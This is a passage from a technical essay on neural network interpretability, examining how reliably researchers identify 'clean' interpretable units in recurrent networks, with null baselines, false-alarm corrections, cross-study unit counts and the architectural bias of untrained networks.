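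Yuan and Shou distinguish finding a real dependence between two series from explaining it, since both may have a common cause. Here the common cause is the text, which determines both the unit's value and the label. A researcher can test whether the current character accounts for the dependence by holding it fixed, for example by comparing the unit's values on the letter *e* inside and outside comments. The invented unit would show no difference. For a unit that responds to the last few characters, the researcher would need to hold all of those fixed.

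### The call for null hypotheses

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions shown. They had run many tests without correcting for the number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI systems needs a similar reckoning, and that researchers should test each finding against an explicit null hypothesis. One such hypothesis is that an untrained baseline would give an equally good result. If *B* is now the number of random networks and *T* is the score of the finding, the test gives

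$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T_{null} \ge T_{observed}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough for the usual 5% threshold.

The paper compares probes for sentiment in BERT, a non-recurrent language model, with probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the copies, although the margin over them was growing in the later layers. The comparison with guessing was too easy to pass. Based on a companion test on parts of speech, the paper explains that the input words already carry much of the information, which survives a pass through random layers. Correcting for the number of tests would not have revealed this problem, because the improvements over guessing were large.

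*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that a well-designed metric can still validate structure no different from a random baseline if the researcher hasn't stated the claim precisely. The salmon paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. That exemption covers browsing heatmaps, but it doesn't cover presenting a cell found that way as an established feature of the network.

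Some researchers now formally correct for chance findings in sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activity with a much larger set of features, few of them active at once. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, took the 512 most active of 32,768 features and made a decoy for each. The decoy imitated the feature's correlations with the other features but had no link of its own to sentiment. Enkhbayar then gave both sets to a sentiment classifier and used the number of features that did worse than their decoys to estimate how often a high score arises by chance. With a cut-off that aims for at most 10% false discoveries, 129 of the 512 features passed.

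Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, because a feature that tracked quotations perfectly would also fail a test for sentiment.

Passing such a test does not show what a feature does, either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) labelled sparse-autoencoder features by the next word or word fragment most over-represented when each feature was active. Its criterion rejected all 16 fake features tried. It then removed the most strongly labelled features from the language models one at a time. Only 45% of them affected predictions of the labelled item clearly more than other predictions, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The labels therefore contain real information, but more than half failed the removal test, which may have missed some real effects.

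### What false alarms do to a count

People who judge heatmaps by eye also make errors, and these matter most when clean cells are rare. Suppose 1% of 512 cells are truly clean, and a viewer accepts 80% of the clean cells and 3% of the others.

| | Truly clean | Not clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the network | 5.1 | 506.9 | 512 |
| Cells the viewer accepts | 4.1 | 15.2 | 19.3 |

The viewer calls about 19 cells clean, but only about 4 of them are. Even a 3% false-alarm rate produces about 15 mistakes, because it applies to the cells that aren't clean, which make up almost the whole network.

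If the viewer's error rates are known, the true share can be worked out from the observed one. The observed share is the true share times the hit rate, plus the remaining share times the false-alarm rate. Solving for the true share gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{hit rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

If this viewer judged 5% of cells clean, the share Karpathy estimated in his blog post, the corrected share would be (0.05 − 0.03)/(0.80 − 0.03), or about 2.6%. In his Shakespeare network, 5% is about 77 cells, of which about 32 would be clean and 45 would be false alarms.

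With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the corrected share would be about 5.1%, and with a rate of 5% it would be zero. Karpathy gave no false-alarm rate, so his figure is compatible with either. A researcher could estimate the rate by colouring passages with a cell's values from elsewhere in the text and mixing these pictures with the real ones. Any label the viewer gave to a mismatched picture would be a false alarm. This would measure mistakes due to chance but not those due to confounds such as the current character, because moving the values breaks their link with that character too.

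### Which published cells vividness protects

Defenders of the published cells can reply that a vivid pattern on a long text is not a chance match. This is a good reply for the quotation cell because the precise timing of its switches is much harder to attribute to chance. The length of its 230-character quotation adds little support, since a slowly changing cell provides little independent evidence within a single quotation.

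Suppose that a 500-character passage contains one quotation, and that each of 512 unrelated cells switches on once and off once at random places. There are 124,750 possible pairs of places, so the chance that at least one cell matches both quotation marks exactly is about 0.4%. If the researcher would accept any of 20 labels, each with its own pair of places, the chance of a match rises to about 8%. If the passage has two quotations and each cell switches on and off twice, the chance that any cell matches both quotations falls below one in 100,000, even with 20 labels.

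By the same reasoning, chance is unlikely to explain the line-length cell, whose value has to jump back up at every line break, if its pattern holds over many lines. The same is true of the cell that is on inside comments and strings and the cell that follows indentation, if their patterns hold over many comments and many blocks of code. Chance is also unlikely to explain the cell for the parentheses after `if` if its pattern holds over many examples, but a further check is needed to show that it doesn't respond to any recent opening parenthesis. A confound is more likely for the web-address cell in Karpathy's blog post, which may be responding to slashes and dots, since these are common in web addresses and rarer elsewhere.

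The sentiment neuron is the least likely of these cells to be a chance find. If half of 10,000 reviews were positive, even the best of 4,096 unrelated units would classify only about 52% of them correctly, and this one scored 92.30% on film reviews. Its label is less certain, because a unit that kept a running balance of positive and negative words would also score well. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found such a balance in nearly all their networks.

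Vivid examples give much less support to the 5% estimate. Authors usually publish their clearest examples, but a count includes every cell the viewer accepted, including doubtful ones, where false alarms are most likely.

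## How many cells are clean?

Karpathy's 5% was his own impression. Later researchers checked every unit in particular recurrent networks, and their counts range from 0% to 78%. Differences between the networks explain some of this range, but the choice of criterion probably explains more, because changing it can change the count for a single network severalfold.

### Five examples for each of 256 units

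Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, studied a one-layer LSTM with 256 units, of the kind in Karpathy's blog post. They trained it on about 6.3 million characters of English Wikipedia, then ran the training text through it again and recorded the five places where each unit's activity was strongest, positive or negative. About 40 units (16%) had patterns that looked meaningful to them. They describe three of the more interesting ones and don't list the rest.

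Five places out of 6.3 million are a tiny sample of what a unit does. One of the three units, called the punctuation unit, seems to respond to closing punctuation marks, but in all five of its examples the mark comes right after a year, as in "in 1921." and "1993-1998)". The label "punctuation after a year" fits these examples just as well, and a few examples from lower in the ranking might have ruled it out.

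The method comes from *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016), which also shows how much a unit's label can depend on the length of the excerpts. For one unit in a network that reads words, the 20 three-word excerpts that activated it most strongly all concerned home electronics, but the top 20 five-word excerpts included "such as beads and cords".

A unit can also pass this kind of test without following the property closely. If only half of a unit's strongest responses have the property, the five examples will all have it with probability 1/32 if they are independent, so about eight of 256 such units would look perfect.

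Kementchedjhieva and Lopez focus mostly on a unit they call the word unit, which often peaks at the last letter of a word. It also peaks after *it* in *its* and after *according* in *accordingly*. They think it more likely that the unit signals the end of a familiar string of letters than that it predicts a space. It doesn't peak at a closing bracket, where a space is likely to follow, and across the whole training text its activity has a correlation of only 0.08 with the probability that the network gives to a space.

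The low correlation also casts some doubt on the label "word unit". Most words have a space after them, and spaces are easy to predict, so a unit that closely followed the ends of words should correlate clearly with the probability of a space. The correlation is only 0.08, which means the two share less than 1% of their variance. The label may describe the unit's peaks well but the rest of its activity badly. The unit's correlation with word ends themselves would help settle this, but Kementchedjhieva and Lopez don't give it.

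They trained a second network to split words into meaningful parts, using what the first network had learned. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of predicted boundaries that are real with the share of real boundaries the network finds, and is 100 when both are perfect. The score was 68.9 for boundaries where a word could have ended, as in *drink+ing*, and 27.6 for the others, as in *dis+like*. This fits their account of how the network finds word parts, but the second network could use all 256 units, so the result is weak evidence about the word unit in particular.

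### One label tested on every unit

In *Tabula nearly rasa*, Hahn and Baroni (2019) directly measured how cells correlated with word ends. They removed the spaces from the English, German and Italian Wikipedias and trained an LSTM and a simple recurrent network on each. The English LSTM had three layers of 1,024 units, and the German and Italian LSTMs had two. The simple recurrent networks had two layers of 2,048 units.

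For each network, Hahn and Baroni drew 10,000 random positions from the training text, half of them at the last letter of a word. They computed every unit's correlation with a variable that is 1 at word ends and 0 elsewhere. Very few units had a high correlation. They took the unit with the strongest correlation in each network and trained a classifier whose only adjustable number was a threshold on that unit's activity. For comparison, they trained another classifier on the whole hidden layer.

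| Network | Best unit's correlation | Accuracy on new words: best unit | Accuracy on new words: whole layer | F1 on running text: best unit | F1 on running text: whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, English | 0.58 | 77.5% | 90.0% | 87.7 | 93.0 |
| LSTM, German | 0.69 | 80.8% | 79.7% | 86.6 | 91.9 |
| LSTM, Italian | 0.57 | 75.5% | 82.9% | 85.6 | 92.2 |
| Simple, English | 0.40 | 65.9% | 76.8% | 65.6 | 90.5 |
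| Simple, German | 0.46 | 67.0% | 75.8% | 70.4 | 85.0 |
| Simple, Italian | 0.46 | 71.4% | 75.9% | 71.3 | 91.5 |

The accuracy test is the stricter of the two. Half of its positions are word ends, so guessing gives 50%, and none of its test words appear among the examples used to set the threshold. On this test, the best LSTM unit did slightly better than the whole layer in German but much worse in English.

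These correlations are far too high to be chance matches on 10,000 randomly drawn positions. Whether any of the units counts as clean depends on the cut-off. In an early version of the analysis, Hahn and Baroni required a correlation of at least 0.70, a figure they call arbitrary, and missed all of these units. They looked again after a reviewer encouraged them to. At 0.70, none of the six networks has a clean unit. At 0.50, each LSTM has at least one, and the simple networks still have none.

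It helps to translate these correlations into error rates. Suppose that a unit's values form two bell curves of equal width, one for positions with the property and one for positions without it. Let *d* be the distance between their centres in standard deviations, and *p* the share of positions with the property. The correlation is then

$$r = \frac{d\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{1 + d^2p(1-p)}}$$

When *p* is one half, a threshold midway between the two centres classifies a fraction Φ(*d*/2) of the positions correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the English LSTM, a correlation of 0.58 gives *d* = 1.42 and a predicted accuracy of 76%, close to the 77.5% that Hahn and Baroni measured. The other five predictions are also within about three percentage points of the measured values.

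On this conversion, the abandoned cut-off of 0.70 corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%, and an accuracy of 95% would require a correlation of about 0.85. The best word-end unit in any of the six networks is therefore a real but rather noisy indicator, wrong about one time in five on new words.

Some of the noise may come from the label. Hahn and Baroni found that, of the 30 word ends the German unit missed most often, 24 were inside common sequences of grammatical or very frequent words, such as *bis zu* ("up to"), and three were inside city names such as *Los Angeles*. Many of the false boundaries came after word parts that can stand alone or that form many compounds, such as *haupt* in *Hauptstadt* ("capital"). They conclude that the unit tracks salient linguistic boundaries at several levels, only some of which are word ends. That is plausible, but they based the broader label on the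 errors and don't score the unit against it.

### Every label against every unit

Sellam and colleagues built DeepBase, a program in which a researcher writes each label as a function that reads a text and returns one number per character. For the label "inside the keyword SELECT", the function turns the database query `SELECT 1 FROM a` into six 1s followed by nine 0s. DeepBase runs the network on the same text, records every unit's activity, and scores each unit against each function, using correlation or one of several other measures.

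The functions needn't be written by hand. For database queries, Sellam and colleagues had a program parse each query and made two functions for each type of phrase in the grammar. One returns 1 throughout the phrase, and the other returns 1 only at its first and last characters. This distinguishes a unit that stays on between two brackets from one that responds only to the brackets. In their standard speed test, 190 functions and 512 units made 97,280 pairs. To save time, DeepBase can stop reading text once its score estimates are precise enough.

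Because so many comparisons produce false positives, DeepBase also checks its results. If some units score highly for "coordinating conjunction", the program takes a sentence containing *and* and replaces that word with *or*, which leaves the label unchanged, or with *chicken*, which changes it. The units' activity should change more with *chicken*.

Sellam and colleagues tried this check on a 16-unit network that read nested brackets with digits giving the depth, as in `0(1(2`. During training, they pushed four of the units to follow the label "nesting level is 4". The two kinds of replacement gave indistinguishable results, and they suggest that the units had learned to recognise the character 4 instead. The same units could therefore count as clean by their scores but fail the check.

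Their best-known counts come from a word-level network that translates English into German. Its encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, has two LSTM layers of 500 units. For each label, they trained a classifier with an L1 penalty on one layer, as Radford and colleagues had done to find the sentiment neuron, and counted the units with nonzero weights. In the second layer, the classifiers used 372 units for verbs, 62 for coordinating conjunctions such as *and* and *but*, and only 9 for punctuation such as the full stop.

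The classifier can give a non-zero weight to a unit that is only slightly more active on verbs, so the 372 units are not necessarily verb cells. The group may be this large because the network has no clean verb unit and the classifier has to add up many weak signals, in which case 372 is evidence of few clean units. When Sellam and colleagues correlated single units with their labels, they mostly found units that followed simple things like full stops and commas, along with one that tracked the length of the sentence. They found no such units in an untrained copy of the network.

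The size of a group also depends on the penalty. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ranked the units of LSTM translation and language models by their weights in similar classifiers. They used two penalties together:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_j |w_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j w_j^2$$

With the first penalty alone, a classifier tends to keep only one of two nearly identical units. Adding the second makes it more likely to keep both. Raising λ₁ removes more units but lowers accuracy, so the number of units in a group depends partly on how much accuracy the researchers choose to give up. For English parts of speech, accuracy was about 93% at a λ₁ of 0.00001, 83% at 0.001 and 48% at 0.01.

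Dalvi and colleagues also found that information about verbs was spread over many more units than information about conjunctions or determiners such as *the*, which agrees with the DeepBase result. A possible explanation for both results is that English has thousands of verbs but only a few coordinating conjunctions, so a classifier can find conjunctions by recognising a handful of words. In Dalvi and colleagues' experiments, giving each English word its most common part of speech was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the classifier on the translation network. The number of units in each group may therefore reflect how many words a label covers as much as how the network stores grammar.

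### Two units out of 1,300

Lakretz and colleagues ablated the network's 1,300 units one at a time and counted a unit only if the network chose the wrong verb form much more often without it. The network was an existing language model that predicts the next word, with two LSTM layers of 650 units each. They tested it on 600 sentences for each combination of sentence type and grammatical number.

Only units 776 and 988, when removed, consistently reduced accuracy to about chance on the hardest sentences, where a noun of the other number stands between the subject and the verb. Unit 776 matters when the subject is plural and unit 988 when it is singular. On sentences like "the boy near the cars greets the guy", accuracy fell from 87.2% to 54.2% without unit 988. Lakretz and colleagues found the same main results in networks trained from other random starting weights.

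The choice of sentences affected even this small count. On a set of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 lowered it by less than 10 points. A researcher who had used only natural sentences could easily have reported one number unit instead of two.

Removing one unit at a time also misses units that have substitutes. No single removal lowered accuracy much on easy sentences such as "the boy probably greets the guy", so Lakretz and colleagues looked for information about grammatical number elsewhere. They found ten more units in the second layer that store whether the most recent noun is singular or plural and switch when another noun arrives. Removing all ten together lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing ten random units did. Single removals identify 2 of the 1,300 units as carrying number, but the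 count rises to at least 12 if it includes units that carry it briefly.

They also searched for units that track sentence structure by training a probe to predict how many phrases are still open at each word, then examining the few units with unusually large weights. One of these, unit 1150, had a clear pattern. Its activity rises between a subject and its verb and drops just after that verb, even when another verb comes in between. Its connections to units 776 and 988 push their forget gates open and their input gates shut, which would protect the stored grammatical number until the verb. The other units the probe picked out had no easily described pattern, although removing the whole group harmed agreement.

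*Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) counts units in the same network by how long their activity reflects earlier text. The network read different texts followed by the same passage, and the paper measured how long each unit's activity still differed during that passage. Of 635 units, about 70% lost the difference in under three words, and only about 13% kept it for more than seven. In a character-level network, over 63% of units lost it in under three characters, and fewer than 15% kept it for more than ten.

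These figures suggest that few units could follow a quotation for 230 characters, but they don't set a strict upper limit on how many could. The two number units carry grammatical number across gaps longer than three words, yet their measured timescales were only about three words, and they ranked around 129th of the 635. Their timescales were probably short because a new subject overwrites the stored number. A quotation cell could also have a short measured timescale if the shared passages often contained quotation marks.

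### A network with labels for most of its channels

The highest share comes from a network that plays a game. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid and tries to get each one onto a target. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a network with three LSTM layers adapted for images, each with 32 channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board, and the network computes all of them with the same weights. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them as follows:

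| What the channel follows | Channels |
|---|---|
| Where a box will move in one direction | 20 |
| Where the player will move in one direction | 10 |
| The player's next move | 8 |
| Movements in two or more directions | 29 |
| Targets, and sometimes boxes or the player | 8 |
| No label | 21 |

Seventy-five channels, or 78%, have a label, but not all of them are clean, because a channel that combines several directions doesn't follow a single property. Without the combined channels and those for targets, 38 remain, or 40% of all channels.

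Taufeeque and colleagues checked the labels by predicting each channel's activity from 17 features of the current board and of future moves. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.77 for target channels, 0.66 for box movements, 0.51 for player movements, 0.48 for combined movements and 0.40 for channels without a label. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, since simple features can't capture gradual changes in a plan, but there is no sharp drop between labelled and unlabelled channels. Their notes on one unlabelled channel read "some box-left-moves?", so a more lenient judge might have labelled it.

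They also wrote an automatic rule that accepts a channel if its activity predicts a movement with an AUC above 0.95. This means that a square where the movement will happen has higher activity than a square where it won't in more than 95% of comparisons. The rule found 38 channels for box or player movements in the network they had labelled by hand, and 28, 36, 35 and 33 in four separately trained networks of the same design.

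The rule's labels for box and player channels had an F1 of 73.7 against the hand labels. Two lists of 38 channels with 28 in common would get that score, so two methods can find similar numbers of clean units but differ considerably on which units are clean.

A Sokoban network might have more clean units than a language model because the game has four directions and three kinds of object, while text has an enormous number of properties that could help with prediction. Each channel also covers the whole board, so one picture shows its response to a hundred squares. Many of the labelled channels are near-duplicates. For example, the 20 box channels cover only four directions. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the extra channels help the network spread a plan across the board faster and keep immediate moves separate from distant ones.

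### Why the counts can't be averaged

The table puts these counts next to the earlier ones. "Score" means that a program applied a numerical criterion, although people chose the criterion.

| Study | Network | Units searched | What a unit needed | Judge | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | Character network, not specified | Not stated | Looks interpretable | Eye | About 5% |
| *Visualising LSTM Activations in Keras* | LSTM | 512 | Shows a pattern | Eye | 3 (0.6%) |
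| Radford and colleagues | Character LSTM | 4,096 | Stands out in a sentiment classifier | Score | 1 (0.02%) |
| Kementchedjhieva and Lopez | Character LSTM | 256 | Five strongest examples look meaningful | Eye | About 40 (16%) |
| Hahn and Baroni | English character LSTM | Up to 3,072 | Correlation of 0.70 with word ends | Score | 0 |
| Hahn and Baroni | Same network | Up to 3,072 | Correlation of 0.50 with word ends | Score | At least 1 |
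| Sellam and colleagues | Translation network, one layer, reads words | 500 | Non-zero weight for verbs | Score | 372 (74%) |
| Sellam and colleagues | Same layer | 500 | Non-zero weight for conjunctions | Score | 62 (12%) |
| Sellam and colleagues | Same layer | 500 | Non-zero weight for punctuation | Score | 9 (2%) |
| Lakretz and colleagues | Word LSTM | 1,300 | Removal brings hard sentences to about chance | Score | 2 (0.2%) |
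| Lakretz and colleagues | Same network | 1,300 | Holds a noun's number, even briefly | Score | At least 12 (0.9%) |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Sokoban network | 96 channels | Has any label | Eye | 75 (78%) |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Same network | 96 channels | Has a label for one direction or the next move | Eye | 38 (40%) |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Five Sokoban networks | 96 channels each | AUC above 0.95 for a movement | Score | 28 to 38 (29–40%) |

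The most informative rows are for networks that appear more than once. Two rows labelled LSTM have counts of 2 and 12, and the same translation layer has counts of 9 and 372. An average over all rows would mostly depend on how many of each kind the table contains.

The number of labels has an especially large effect on the count. In their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) distinguish methods that start from a unit and look for its label from methods that start from a label and look for its units. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez started from units, accepted any label, and found 40 meaningful units out of 256, or 16%. If each followed a different property, a search for just one of those properties would have found 1 unit in 256, or 0.4%. The 16% and the near-zero counts for word ends could therefore describe quite similar networks.

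People who judge units by eye can miss interpretable ones, as well as see patterns that aren't there. Sajjad and colleagues point out that people have difficulty interpreting a unit with several roles, and that looking at units individually is a poor way to find groups that work together. A viewer will probably pass over a unit that responds to both brackets and dates, even though it might score well as a detector of text inside brackets. But researchers can only score units on properties they have thought to specify.

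Looking only at the strongest examples tends to make units seem cleaner than they are, because it ignores their moderate activity. A correlation over all positions includes that activity, but it also depends on how common the property is. The English word-end unit has a correlation of 0.58 when half of the positions are word ends. By the formula given earlier, a unit that separated positions with its property from the rest equally well would have a correlation of only 0.20 if the property covered 2% of the text, so a cut-off of 0.50 would reject it while accepting the word-end unit.

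Character networks and word networks also have different tasks. A word network receives *and* as a single input, so a unit can detect conjunctions without any memory. A character network has to assemble the word from three letters and distinguish it from the start of *Andrew*. Tracking where words end helps a character network but has no purpose in a word network, whose input is already divided into words.

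### What a comparable count would need

To compare two networks, a researcher would have to choose the labels before looking at any unit. For character networks, the labels might include quotations, brackets, comments, position in the line and word ends, each written as a function, as DeepBase requires. Applying the same list to every network would give the share of units that match each label and the share that match at least one. It would also be useful to report how many distinct labels were matched, since twenty units that match four directions are not twenty different findings.

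The score should not depend on how common the property is. One option is to average the accuracy on positions with the property and the accuracy on positions without it, using new text and a threshold fixed beforehand. The researcher should also say whether the score uses the cell state or the hidden state, and should check whether the current character could explain the result instead.

No single cut-off is obviously right, so it is most useful to publish every unit's score, which readers could use to see how the count changes between 80% and 95%. Hahn and Baroni's experience with 0.70 shows what can be missed without those scores. It also matters to report counts for separately trained copies of the network, because Taufeeque and colleagues found anywhere from 28 to 38 channels when they applied the same rule to the same design.

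Of the counts in the table, the one from their automatic rule comes closest to this standard, with fixed labels, a fixed cut-off and five networks. But they tested each channel with several shifts of the board and both signs of the activity, so every channel had more than one chance to pass.

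## Why an untrained recurrent network already shows patterns

Counting clean units isn't enough to tell how many of them training produced. An untrained network has random weights, but its input is ordinary text, which leaves traces in the network's state that a viewer can mistake for something learned. Researchers noticed such traces in the late 1980s and had explained them by 2004. The explanation also predicts which kinds of cell a random network can imitate.

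### Similar endings give similar states

Take the simple recurrent network again, with *W* and *V* for its two tables of weights:

$$h_t = \tanh(Wh_{t-1} + Vx_t)$$

Suppose that it reads two different passages that end with the same characters. When the shared ending begins, the two states may be far apart. From then on, each step adds the same $Vx_t$ in both cases, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. Multiplying by *W* shrinks the difference if the weights are small enough, and tanh can't stretch it again because its slope is never more than 1. If *W* multiplies every distance by at most *c*, then after *k* shared characters

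$$\lVert h_k - h'_k \rVert \le c^k \lVert h_0 - h'_0 \rVert$$

With *c* = 0.5, at most about 3% of the original distance remains after five shared characters, and 0.1% after ten. For 1% to remain after 230 characters, *c* would have to be at least 0.98.

A contraction is a map that shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004), in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, used contraction to show that the states of a network with small random weights group by recent input. All passages ending in *e* lead to states in one region of the state space, those ending in *he* to a smaller region inside it, and those ending in *the* to a smaller one still. The text and the contraction produce this grouping without any training.

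*Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* proves that a definite memory machine, whose output depends only on a fixed number of recent symbols, can approximate any contracting recurrent network as closely as desired. Conversely, for every such machine, some contracting network performs the same computation.

### A space detector that nobody trained

The argument concerns whole states, but it has consequences for single units. Imagine a unit that keeps half of its previous value, ignores the other units, and happens to have a large input weight for the space. On the text `to be or`, its values would be these:

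| Character | Input weight | Unit's value |
|---|---|---|
| t | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| o | −0.2 | −0.15 |
| space | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.51 |
| e | −0.1 | 0.15 |
| space | 1.0 | 0.79 |
| o | −0.2 | 0.19 |
| r | 0.0 | 0.10 |

In a heatmap, this unit would light up at every space and fade over the next letter or two. A viewer could reasonably label it "just after a space" or "start of a word".

Random weights will produce some units like this. *War and Peace* has 87 distinct characters, so if a unit's input weights are drawn independently from the same range, the space has a 2/87 chance of getting the largest or smallest weight. That would happen in about 12 units in a layer of 512. Not all 12 would respond distinctly to the space, because another character's weight will often be nearly as extreme. But every unit has some character that affects it most, and a viewer who accepts any label can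 look for that character.

The chance is much lower in a network that reads whole words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the full stop would have the highest or lowest weight in only one unit in 5,000. This may be why Sellam and colleagues found no punctuation units in the untrained copy of their translation network.

### The forget gate before training

In an LSTM with small random weights, the total inside each gate is close to zero, so each gate sits near σ(0) = 0.5. The cell's update is then roughly

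$$c_t \approx 0.5\,c_{t-1} + 0.5\,g_t$$

The cell loses half of its stored value at every character, so just under 0.1% (0.5¹⁰) remains after ten. Programmers often start the forget gate's bias at 1 to give the network a longer memory, which raises the gate to σ(1) = 0.73. About 4% of a stored value then remains after ten characters, and less than 10⁻³¹ of it after 230.

A cell's own forget gate isn't the only way for a value to survive, because cells also influence one another through the hidden state. While all the values are small, *h* is about half of *c*, and it re-enters the cells through an input gate that is half open. For the layer as a whole, this gives

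$$c_t \approx (0.5\,I + 0.25\,W_g)\,c_{t-1} + \text{input}$$

where *I* leaves a vector unchanged and $W_g$ holds the weights from *h* to the candidates. With 240 cells, roughly the size estimated earlier for a layer of the *War and Peace* network, and weights between −0.08 and 0.08, $W_g$ lengthens a vector by a factor of at most about 1.43. Each step therefore multiplies the distance between two cell states by at most about 0.86. Up to 22% of a difference could remain after ten characters, far more than the forget gate alone would allow, but after 230 characters less than 10⁻¹⁵ would be left.

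The values in such an untrained network are also small, mostly below 0.1 in size. On the fixed colour scale from −1 to +1 that Karpathy and colleagues used, the network would look almost blank despite its patterns. A fair comparison has to rescale each unit's colours or use a measure that ignores scale, such as correlation.

### Which cells a random network could imitate

An untrained network with small weights should contain units that seem to detect recent characters, but none that hold a value over a long distance. A unit like the punctuation unit that Kementchedjhieva and Lopez described could also appear in such a network, because "punctuation after a year" depends on only about five characters. So could one like Karpathy's web-address cell. Web addresses can be long, but their slashes and dots keep recurring, and each one could renew a response that would otherwise fade.

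Such a network could not produce the quotation cell that stayed on for 230 characters, or a cell whose activation falls steadily over a line of about 70. A random unit with a large weight for the quotation mark would activate at the opening mark, fade within a few letters, and activate again at the closing mark, which is the same character. It could respond a little differently to the two marks, because an opening mark usually follows a space and a closing mark usually follows a comma or full stop, but that difference would soon fade as well. On a very short quotation, like the one in `Say "no" now`, the unit might look like a quotation cell.

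The same prediction limits what we can conclude from a baseline about the easier cells. If random networks have space detectors, then one can appear without training. Training may still have made a particular space detector in a trained network sharper, or led the network to use it for prediction.

### Elman's word classes

In the early experiments, researchers studied whole states rather than single units, and Elman (1990) warned in *Finding Structure in Time* that one unit's activity may be uninterpretable by itself. Elman trained a simple recurrent network with 150 units to predict the next word in 10,000 generated sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate". Each of the 29 words had its own position in the input, so nothing in the input marked a word as a noun or a verb.

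After the network had gone through the text six times, Elman recorded its state at every word, about 27,500 states, and averaged the states for each of the 29 words. A clustering program then joined the most similar averages into a tree. The tree split first into verbs and nouns, and the nouns split into animate and inanimate. Further down, humans separated from animals, and large animals from small. Elman concluded that the network had learned these classes.

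In a footnote, Elman reports an objection from Tony Plate. The network's state at a word depends partly on the words before it, and words of the same class tend to follow similar words. Their average states will therefore resemble one another, and this "could occur even without learning". The contraction argument explains why, since the state at *cat* in an untrained network is mostly a response to *cat* but also holds a weaker trace of the earlier words.

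Elman responded by clustering all the individual states without averaging. This produced the same tree, and no state landed in another word's branch. The check is useful but doesn't fully answer Plate. An untrained network would probably keep the 29 words apart too, since each has its own input weights, and nouns could still cluster together higher up the tree because similar words precede them. Clustering the untrained network's states would have tested this directly, but Elman doesn't report doing so.

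In another experiment, Elman froze the weights and replaced *man* everywhere with a new word, *zog*, which took the place of *man* in the tree. The network had learned nothing about *zog*, so the word's position must have come from the contexts it appeared in. Elman compares this to guessing the meaning of a new word from its context. The result also shows that averaging can put a word in the right class before the network has learned anything about that word, although the rest of this network was trained.

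### Kolen's random networks

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained networks on strings from the Reber grammar, a small diagram of states joined by lettered arrows that psychologists use to generate test strings. Their trained network recognised the grammar perfectly, and its internal states formed clusters that carried information about the path through the grammar. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, points out that the same researchers had also published a cluster diagram made before training, in which the internal states were already grouped by the most recent letter.

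Kolen then tried the grammar on an untrained network. It had two units, so that its states could be plotted, and Kolen drew its weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Kolen used the logistic function instead of tanh. Its slope is at most 1/4, so over 99.7% of networks drawn this way are contractions, even though the weights are not small.

Kolen ran every Reber string of up to eight letters through the network and clustered the resulting states, which grouped by the last two letters read. In this grammar, the last two letters are enough to identify the current state of the diagram. For example, an X leads to one state after a T or an S and to a different state after another X. The clusters matched the grammar even though the network had never been trained on it. Kolen found the same kind of grouping in a second type of random network, in which each letter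 also changes how the network uses its previous state.

Kolen concludes that the most cited "discovery" attributed to training recurrent networks does not depend on training. On this view, training mostly adjusts how the output layer uses clusters that already exist. The experiment supports this for the Reber grammar, an unusually favorable case because remembering two letters is enough. It doesn't show that the same would happen in a language where the relevant symbol is twenty steps back. Kolen also notes that a single layer of output weights would have difficulty telling valid strings from invalid ones in the random network, so training still matters even for this grammar.

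### How much training adds

According to Tiňo and colleagues, Christiansen and Chater trained simple recurrent networks in 1999 on artificial languages with increasingly complex recursion. They analysed the networks' states with discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate known groups, and found some useful organisation before training. They called this the architectural bias of recurrent networks and recommended comparing the states before and after training, but they didn't explain where the bias came from.

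Tiňo and colleagues also measured how well an untrained network's states could predict the next symbol. They ran the training sequence through a network with 16 units and divided its states into at most 300 regions. They counted which symbols followed the states in each region and used the counts to predict the next symbol. The recurrent weights stayed random, and only the counts came from the data. They repeated each experiment ten times with new random weights.

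One sequence recorded 10,000 changes in the intensity of a chaotic laser, each reduced to one of four symbols. The next symbol is mostly predictable from recent ones. The other sequence came from an artificial language in which every 1 needs a later 3 and every 2 a later 4, correctly nested like two kinds of bracket, as in 122443. The longest strings had 20 symbols. For comparison, the researchers used a variable memory length Markov model, which counts what followed recent symbols and looks further back only where that improves its predictions.

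The scores below are average losses computed with base-4 logarithms, so perfect prediction scores 0 and assigning equal probability to all four symbols scores 1.

| Predictor | Laser | Nested language |
|---|---|---|
| Variable memory length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
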